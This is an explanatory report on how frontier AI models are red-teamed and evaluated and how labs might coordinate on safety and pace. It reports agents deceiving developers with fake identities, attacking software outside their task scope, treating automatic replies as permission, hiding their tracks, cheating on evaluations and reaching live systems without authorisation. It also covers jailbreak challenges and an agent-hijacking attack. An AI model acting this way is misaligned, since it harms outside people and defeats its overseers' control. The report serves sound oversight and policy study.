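A campaign starts from a threat model. Ahmad and colleagues phrase the opening question as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, hacking and power-seeking behaviour, so it needed scientists and security specialists. For DALL-E 3, it worried more about misleading images and bias, which require other kinds of expertise. OpenAI's staff usually pick the first topics because they have seen the early test results. The outside experts can add more topics, but the lab may not have invited anyone who would think of a danger its staff had missed.

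The lab also decides which version of the model the testers get, and each version answers a different question.

| Version tested | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Abilities the lab must plan for | How the finished product behaves, and any ability that later training adds |
| Model trained to refuse, without outer filters | Whether the refusals hold | The filters and monitoring around the model |
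| Nearly finished product | Whether most protections work together | Account bans and the lab's response to abuse |
| Released product | Everything a customer would meet | The chance to fix a fault before launch |

Testers usually sign a confidentiality agreement. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI pays them in money or subsidised computing power and says the payment never depends on the result. Testers who spend their days producing violent or abusive material can suffer psychological harm, and early access can give a tester with other interests an unfair advantage in research or business.

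During testing, some people explore freely while others work through an assigned list of harms. They record each request and answer, how serious they think the result is, and why. Policy staff and engineers at the lab then have to decide whether each finding shows a broken rule, a missing rule, or behaviour the lab is content to allow.

Finding a serious attack can depend on testers continuing to work on flaws that first seem harmless. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but its experts then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A successful attacker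 could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonated the user on other websites.

After fixing a problem, the lab tests the model again. OpenAI turns testers' requests into automatic tests that it can repeat on later models. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more requests modelled on the testers' own. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran new automated attacks and checked that the model resisted jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. The second check can only confirm that known weaknesses are fixed. The lab usually publishes a summary in the model's system card, so most readers learn about the testers' work from the lab's own account.

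### Bounties, hired experts and governments

A bug bounty pays anyone who finds a specified kind of fault. Anthropic runs its model safety bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to block requests about weapons and similar dangers.

In February 2025 the two companies ran a public challenge against those filters. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the target was a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prize was $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels, or $20,000 for doing so with a single universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne, 339 participants held more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and four teams passed every level. One used a universal jailbreak and another came close.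 Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $160 per participant, which is a very low price for that much effort. But a challenge that pays only four teams can't count on attracting so many volunteers every time, and it will uncover only the kinds of faults it offers to pay for.

Specialist firms can spend longer on one subject. Irregular, a security company, had Astra attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges and no success on the "Elite" ones. Irregular also thanks OpenAI in the report for its "commitment to testing and security", which would be unusual in a financial audit.

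Government institutes bring knowledge that private testers lack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can use national security expertise to judge risks. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and AISI reported on the tests that November and December. Publicly funded institutes don't depend on labs for money, but they still need a lab's permission to test an unreleased model because these arrangements are voluntary.

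### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and it holds every time. If the safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it holds all 100 times is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives roughly the same answer for larger tests. A thousand clean attempts lower the limit to 0.3%, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean attempts.

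These limits matter because attackers can keep trying. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts will pass a 100-attempt test about nine times out of ten. An attacker who then makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. A hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to a hundred independent ones. Real attackers learn from each refusal and share what works, and a single universal jailbreak can defeat a system that refused every earlier attempt. In Anthropic's challenge, the success rate per message would have looked tiny, yet two teams found general or nearly general methods. A year later, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A low failure rate against a fixed list of attacks is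 therefore good evidence that a system resists those attacks, but much weaker evidence that it will resist future attackers.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to generalize results much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem gets worse as testers move from a single model to a system, and from a system to many agents working together.

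### Two tests of Astra that disagree

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its task. The test ran in a simulation with no connection to live systems, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, were switched off. Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that others use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

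AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI had reported nearly the reverse. In its own test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol often tried to break into the surrounding systems and Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks.

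Both sets of results may be accurate, since Astra may behave well in situations like the July escape and badly when a shortcut involves someone else's software. A policy team that had seen only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model to trust. AISI published its result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

AISI's figures have limits too. The main one is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them. The samples may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, a result of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, which is close to Sol's.

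### How much time and access the testers had

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), older evaluations often consisted of questioning a model as a chatbot user would. A test of an agent can run for days, so its length affects the results.

In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, it would have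 missed at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes.

Perfect scores from small samples are also less certain than they look. By the same calculation, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

The set-up overstated the threat of a real attack in some ways and understated it in others. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. The network had automatic protection but no security staff watching it, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The models' own safeguards were also off. But AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. The test supports the claim that these models can break through strong technical defences by themselves when nobody intervenes, but it didn't measure whether a company's security team would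 catch them.

A model can also get a high score by cheating. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who reads only the final score, and not the record of how the model reached it, may overestimate the model's skill.

### When testing reached real people

AISI ran a routine test that July with internet access switched on. Seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks, one old and one new, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

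In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people to run harmful files. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person being alert.

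Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. These rates aren't a fair estimate of how often either model would misbehave again, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. The other five models had only 44 runs between them, about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. No incidents in nine runs is compatible with a misbehavior rate of up to 28%, so those models' clean records are only weak evidence that they behave well.

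The behaviour began on 25 July, in an evaluation that nobody was watching live. AISI noticed it on the 28th, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

The programmer Simon Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising", arguing that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters were bound to attack real targets. AISI partly agrees. Its prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits but, as OpenAI noted in its own account, included no rules on how they could use the internet. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task by permitted means. Open internet access let the agents reach real people, but it doesn't explain why they deceived them. Some agents misbehaved even when they had correct instructions for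 a legitimate solution.

CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reported that a private cybersecurity tester had disclosed a case similar to AISI's. Anthropic disclosed in late July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own evaluations. A configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet, so both the lab and its supplier contributed to the failure.

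The clearest changes since then concern how testers set up evaluations. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is adding monitors that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It ran the December tests with the internet off, so the configuration error in Zero Energy spoiled part of an experiment but exposed no one outside. Contracts also need updating, because older ones mostly protect the lab's secrets. They should at least settle who watches a run, who can stop it, and who tells a victim. Neither the volunteer on GitHub nor the three organisations had agreed to take part.

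### Who controls the testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers. They can find those blind spots only if they are free to look where the lab has not. But the lab usually picks the testers, grants their access and has a say in what they publish.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided good access, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited chain of thought. METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Nothing suggests that they removed any criticism, but readers can't tell from the post whether they did, so METR was right to put the disclosure first.

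In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports, removed only confidential information, and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

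Labs worry most that an evaluator working in their offices could carry secrets to a rival. This is reasonable, since few organisations do this work and several of them serve more than one lab. But the facts a lab most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones that explain why the model misbehaves.

An evaluator that depends on a lab's money has a reason to please the lab, while a non-profit that refuses the money may be too small for the job. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the question of who pays these groups. A public levy on labs, with someone other than the labs assigning the evaluators, would remove most of the conflict of interest, but it would require a law.

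### Testing without an invitation

Many useful testers are academics or hobbyists working without a lab's invitation, who risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking its terms of use. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that labs should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Without it, the people willing to test are mostly those the lab has approved. In 2025 they also called for standard flaw reports and a way to send each one to every company affected, because a trick that works on one lab's model often works on others.

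Even well-connected testers struggle to get labs to fix the problems they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave draws on his experience running FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many labs before release. He says labs listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix, and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier companies with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

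The labs have a case for keeping limits, because a newly published jailbreak helps criminals until the lab fixes it, and a good-faith tester looks just like an attacker. Anthropic wrote of its Fable 5 model that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It planned to block hacking requests, including those for red-teaming and bug bounties, until it could better identify legitimate users.

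This is a good reason to leave the filters on for strangers, but not to threaten them with a lawsuit for reporting that the filters failed. A safe harbour doesn't oblige a lab to switch anything off, and it can require testers to report privately first and stop once they have proven the fault. However, a lab can only excuse attacks on its own systems, and in July the agents went into somebody else's.

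### What became of the September pledges

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for weeks or months and can follow a model through training, instead of receiving a finished version shortly before launch. Amodei pledged to host such evaluators in September 2026, with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter against that kind of commercial tie. If Faculty also counts as a new evaluator under Anthropic's classification, Anthropic can withhold approval from a report it paid for.

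By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but warned that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Even with wide access, six people also have to choose what to read and may miss important documents.

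OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
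|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it interviews; it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
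| Transluce: six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The assessors get some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A tester with only a finished model would see far less. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

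The arrangement still isn't what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi observed that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. Balesni wrote that before he left, he watched evaluators bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, since Altman had already publicly committed to it.

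OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Lama Ahmad, first author of the 2024 paper and now in charge of OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the access as "deep".

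Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow the six-week pilot with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence model release decisions. Apollo's four months of work should end at about the same time. Its reports will be the first good test of the redaction rules, particularly if Apollo finds something that OpenAI would rather not confirm.

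## How do competing labs agree on best practice?

Amodei could open Anthropic to embedded evaluators without any other company's agreement. Slowing down is harder, because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals. Many safety practices raise the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a few extra weeks of testing also delay a launch.

### Why both labs ship

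Suppose two labs can each release a new model now or delay it for more safety work. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is Lab A's and the second is Lab B's.

| | B delays | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A ships** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B delays, lab A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by shipping. A does better by shipping in either case, and so does B. Both therefore ship and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses the term for the labs' position.

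A penalty changes the choice most directly. If a lab loses 2 points in fines or lost contracts for shipping early, its payoff falls from 4 to 2 when it ships alone and from 1 to −1 when both labs ship. Delay is then better whatever the other lab does. Any penalty above 1 point has this effect.

It can also help that labs face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each lab delays until the other ships early, and after that always ships early. A lab that ships early first gets 4 in that round and 1 in each later round. If there is a 50% chance of another round each time, it can expect 5 in total, compared with 6 if both keep delaying. Delaying is at least as good as shipping early when that chance is one in three or higher.

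But each lab has to be able to see what the other is doing. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the lab that cheats gets the payoff of 4 twice, and the chance of another round must then be at least 58% for delay to be the better choice. Training runs, unlike launches, are not public, which is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

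A lead that could be decisive makes cooperation even harder. If shipping alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of another round would have to be at least 78% for cooperation to hold, even with perfect verification. Recursive self-improvement could raise the value of shipping alone in this way, because a lab whose models build better models might never have to deal with its rivals as equals again.

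### Where the example misleads

Safety can win customers. A bank may refuse to buy a model with a record of breaking into other companies' systems, and the lost sale works like a penalty for the lab that built it.

An accident at one lab also harms the others, through public distrust and hurried laws. This shared risk changes behaviour less than one might expect, because each lab counts only its own share of the damage. Suppose each early launch does 0.9 in expected damage to each of two labs. Each lab still does slightly better by launching early, so both do, and each ends up with a payoff of −0.8 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had waited.

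The payoffs may also be wrong. Executives who believe that a rushed model could cause a catastrophe might value joint delay at 5, above the 4 they would get by shipping alone. Each lab would then delay if it trusted the other to do the same, and would ship only out of fear that the other would. Verification might then be enough without any penalty. Much of what lab leaders say in public fits these revised payoffs, but they give up little by saying it.

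### How a practice spreads

So far, labs have arrived at common practice mostly by copying one another, which doesn't require any lab to sign an agreement with a rival. One lab publishes a practice, others adopt it, a forum or outside group writes down the shared version, and governments start to ask for it.

Frontier safety policies went through all of these stages in about two years. METR proposed the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own policies. METR described the policies' common features in August 2024. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such a policy, and the European Union's code of practice asked signatories to define measurable risk levels.

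In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes much of the copying between labs to recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates do this. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

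Amodei has a stake in this account, because he also uses it to justify building frontier models. He offers no figures, and nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked it. It is plausible for practices that recruits can see and that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a policy, but less so for a long delay, which harms a lab far more than losing a few candidates. He also admits that the leading company has the most influence over others, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

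Copying can lower standards too, which is the risk in the clause that lets OpenAI's leaders weaken safeguards in response to a rival.

### What twelve policies had in common

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies.

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
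| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A plan to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

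The three elements that every company adopted are among the easiest to satisfy, since almost any safeguard, oversight body or promise of revision counts. Companies were less willing to say when they would stop development or to promise the tests most likely to produce unwelcome results. This pattern roughly matches the prediction from the two-lab example.

METR recorded whether an element was present, not how demanding it was, so even a count of twelve may hide large differences. The comparison also went out of date quickly, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the rewrite that replaced it two months later dropped the promise to pause.

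The policies also cover different dangers. METR found that biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research were the most common subjects. Google DeepMind's policy covers these along with harmful manipulation and misalignment. Meta and Cohere both have frontier safety policies, but the two address largely different harms. Meta's is limited to cyber attacks and to chemical and biological risks, while Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

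### Why agreeing on a principle is not enough

Experts had agreed on most of the principles before most of these policies existed. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists from labs, universities and civil society what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with each of the survey's 50 statements. For five practices, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should adopt them: risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, limits on how people may use them, and red-teaming.

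The researchers chose whom to invite and a little under half did not answer, so the results do not represent everyone who works on AI. Respondents could also agree easily because nobody had to accept a particular test, deadline or cost. A standard would turn a principle such as "Labs should test for dangerous capabilities" into specific requirements: which test to run, on which version of the model, how hard to try to draw out the capabilities, what result counts as dangerous, and who decides.

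Companies can agree on the principle and still set very different thresholds, as the biological ones in METR's comparison show. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold at the time required significant help both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it. On a literal reading, a model that helped only with making a weapon could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

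Labs even label people's skill levels differently. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, while Microsoft describes someone with a scientific or technical education as medium-skilled. So two companies could run the same experiment with the same students and describe the result quite differently.

Labs need these details to hold one another to an agreement, because a lab can't respond to a rival's breach unless the two have agreed on what counts as one.

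### The Frontier Model Forum and the public pledges

The labs work out such details through their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research, shares information among its members and writes down what they regard as good practice. In 2025 it published a series of technical reports on risk thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and third-party assessment. Its members also signed an agreement that year to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities.

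The forum is useful because staff who run the same kind of test can compare methods in private. But its members fund it, and it cannot punish a company that ignores its advice, so its reports are likely to describe what members already do or find tolerable.

Governments have obtained broader promises, though none of the three main sets created an official inspector.

| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises | Who checks |
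|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; nine more companies by July 2024 | Test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, help people identify AI-generated content | Nobody with formal authority |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies from several continents; four more later | Publish a frontier safety policy, and do not develop or release a model whose risks cannot be kept below the company's stated limits | Nobody with formal authority; outsiders can read what the companies publish |
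| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee | The auditor or evaluator that each company works with, and its own board committee |

The Seoul commitments were more specific than those of 2023 because they required each company to publish a document, and outsiders could check whether it had. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one.

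The 2026 accord goes further by bringing in outside auditors, but it is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after being tested in very different ways.

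The accord's wording could also let weak controls pass an audit. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended". An auditor who followed this wording closely would confirm that a company's alarms worked without asking whether it had enough of them.

The signers promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually fill that gap. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier pledges, are not among the six companies.

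### "Pacing the Frontier"

These pledges concern how labs build and release models. On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about how fast labs build them. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

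The statement asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. A person could sign it while opposing any slowdown now, but some signers wanted much more. Axios quoted Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who compared the coming growth in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and argued that labs must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Altman was more tentative, saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

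The letter did not bind any company, and employees gave up very little by signing it. Its main value was showing each lab that senior people at rival labs were worried too. Knowing this makes a deal easier if the problem is a lack of trust, but it makes little difference if each lab would still gain by shipping alone.

Amodei's September essay went beyond the letter by arguing that labs must slow down now. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment research. He wants labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, and he wants governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states afterwards. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to start setting voluntary standards before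 any law passes, because legislation is slow.

### The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

On 15 September 2026, three days after that essay appeared, OpenAI's Chris Lehane disclosed that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the talks had been under way for several weeks, so they must have begun before the essay.

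The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The Information had reported that the companies were working on an industry standards body. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Altman reportedly told employees that they would have to create such a body without relying on the US government to lead. Nearly all of this comes from one company's policy chief or from unnamed sources, and none of the three companies published an agenda.

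By early December the talks had apparently produced no public standard, standards body or joint limit on pace. The accord gave the companies another reason to meet but set no limit either. The labs took the visible steps since September separately.

In *AI #197*, thezvi noted on 4 December that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help with pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A shared measure of pace would be an advance, because nobody can enforce a limit on pace without measuring it. But labs would first have to agree on the test text and the method of calculation, since both affect the result. Lower perplexity also does not reliably indicate that a model is more dangerous.

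Anthropic made a larger sacrifice. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei said on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Neither lab would delay alone in the two-lab example, so this is modest evidence that the real payoffs differ from the example's. The evidence isn't stronger because six weeks may not set Anthropic back much, and only Anthropic knows what schedule it would otherwise have followed.

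Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its 19 October roadmap that rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address how quickly research proceeds. If Anthropic decides not to publish the framework, it will explain why. The target is therefore easy to meet, and a framework would not by itself commit Anthropic to slow down.

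### How competition law limits a slowdown

Antitrust law might bar labs from agreeing on a slowdown even if they trusted one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn deals between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, whatever the motive, and a promise by leading labs to hold back new models looks a lot like a deal to restrict output.

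A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. After the Anthropic Institute raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

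Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk. A lab can copy a rival's published policy without making an agreement. Courts generally weigh the benefits of joint technical standards against the harm to competition, so a shared test for hacking ability would probably survive a legal challenge if outsiders could use it too. Exchanging warnings about an attack is safer than exchanging launch dates. But a safety standard can also affect who may sell what, and when. A strict threshold that one lab helped write might keep another lab's model off the market.

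American officials have left it unclear how far competitors can cooperate under antitrust law. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary critical of the labs' cooperation.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. But the case gives company lawyers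 a reason to discourage labs from openly exchanging promises, which is how many safety practices have spread.

### What the labs have asked governments to permit

Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Lehane said that OpenAI's current talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. The two positions are compatible if those talks cover safety methods but not the pace of development.

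Reports also differ on how broad the request is. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* called Amodei's proposal narrow. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The headline suggests the administration thought the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors.

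Critics with quite different politics agree. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption a ruse and argued that companies could hold safety talks without it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that costly rules would stifle new companies and strengthen established ones such as Anthropic.

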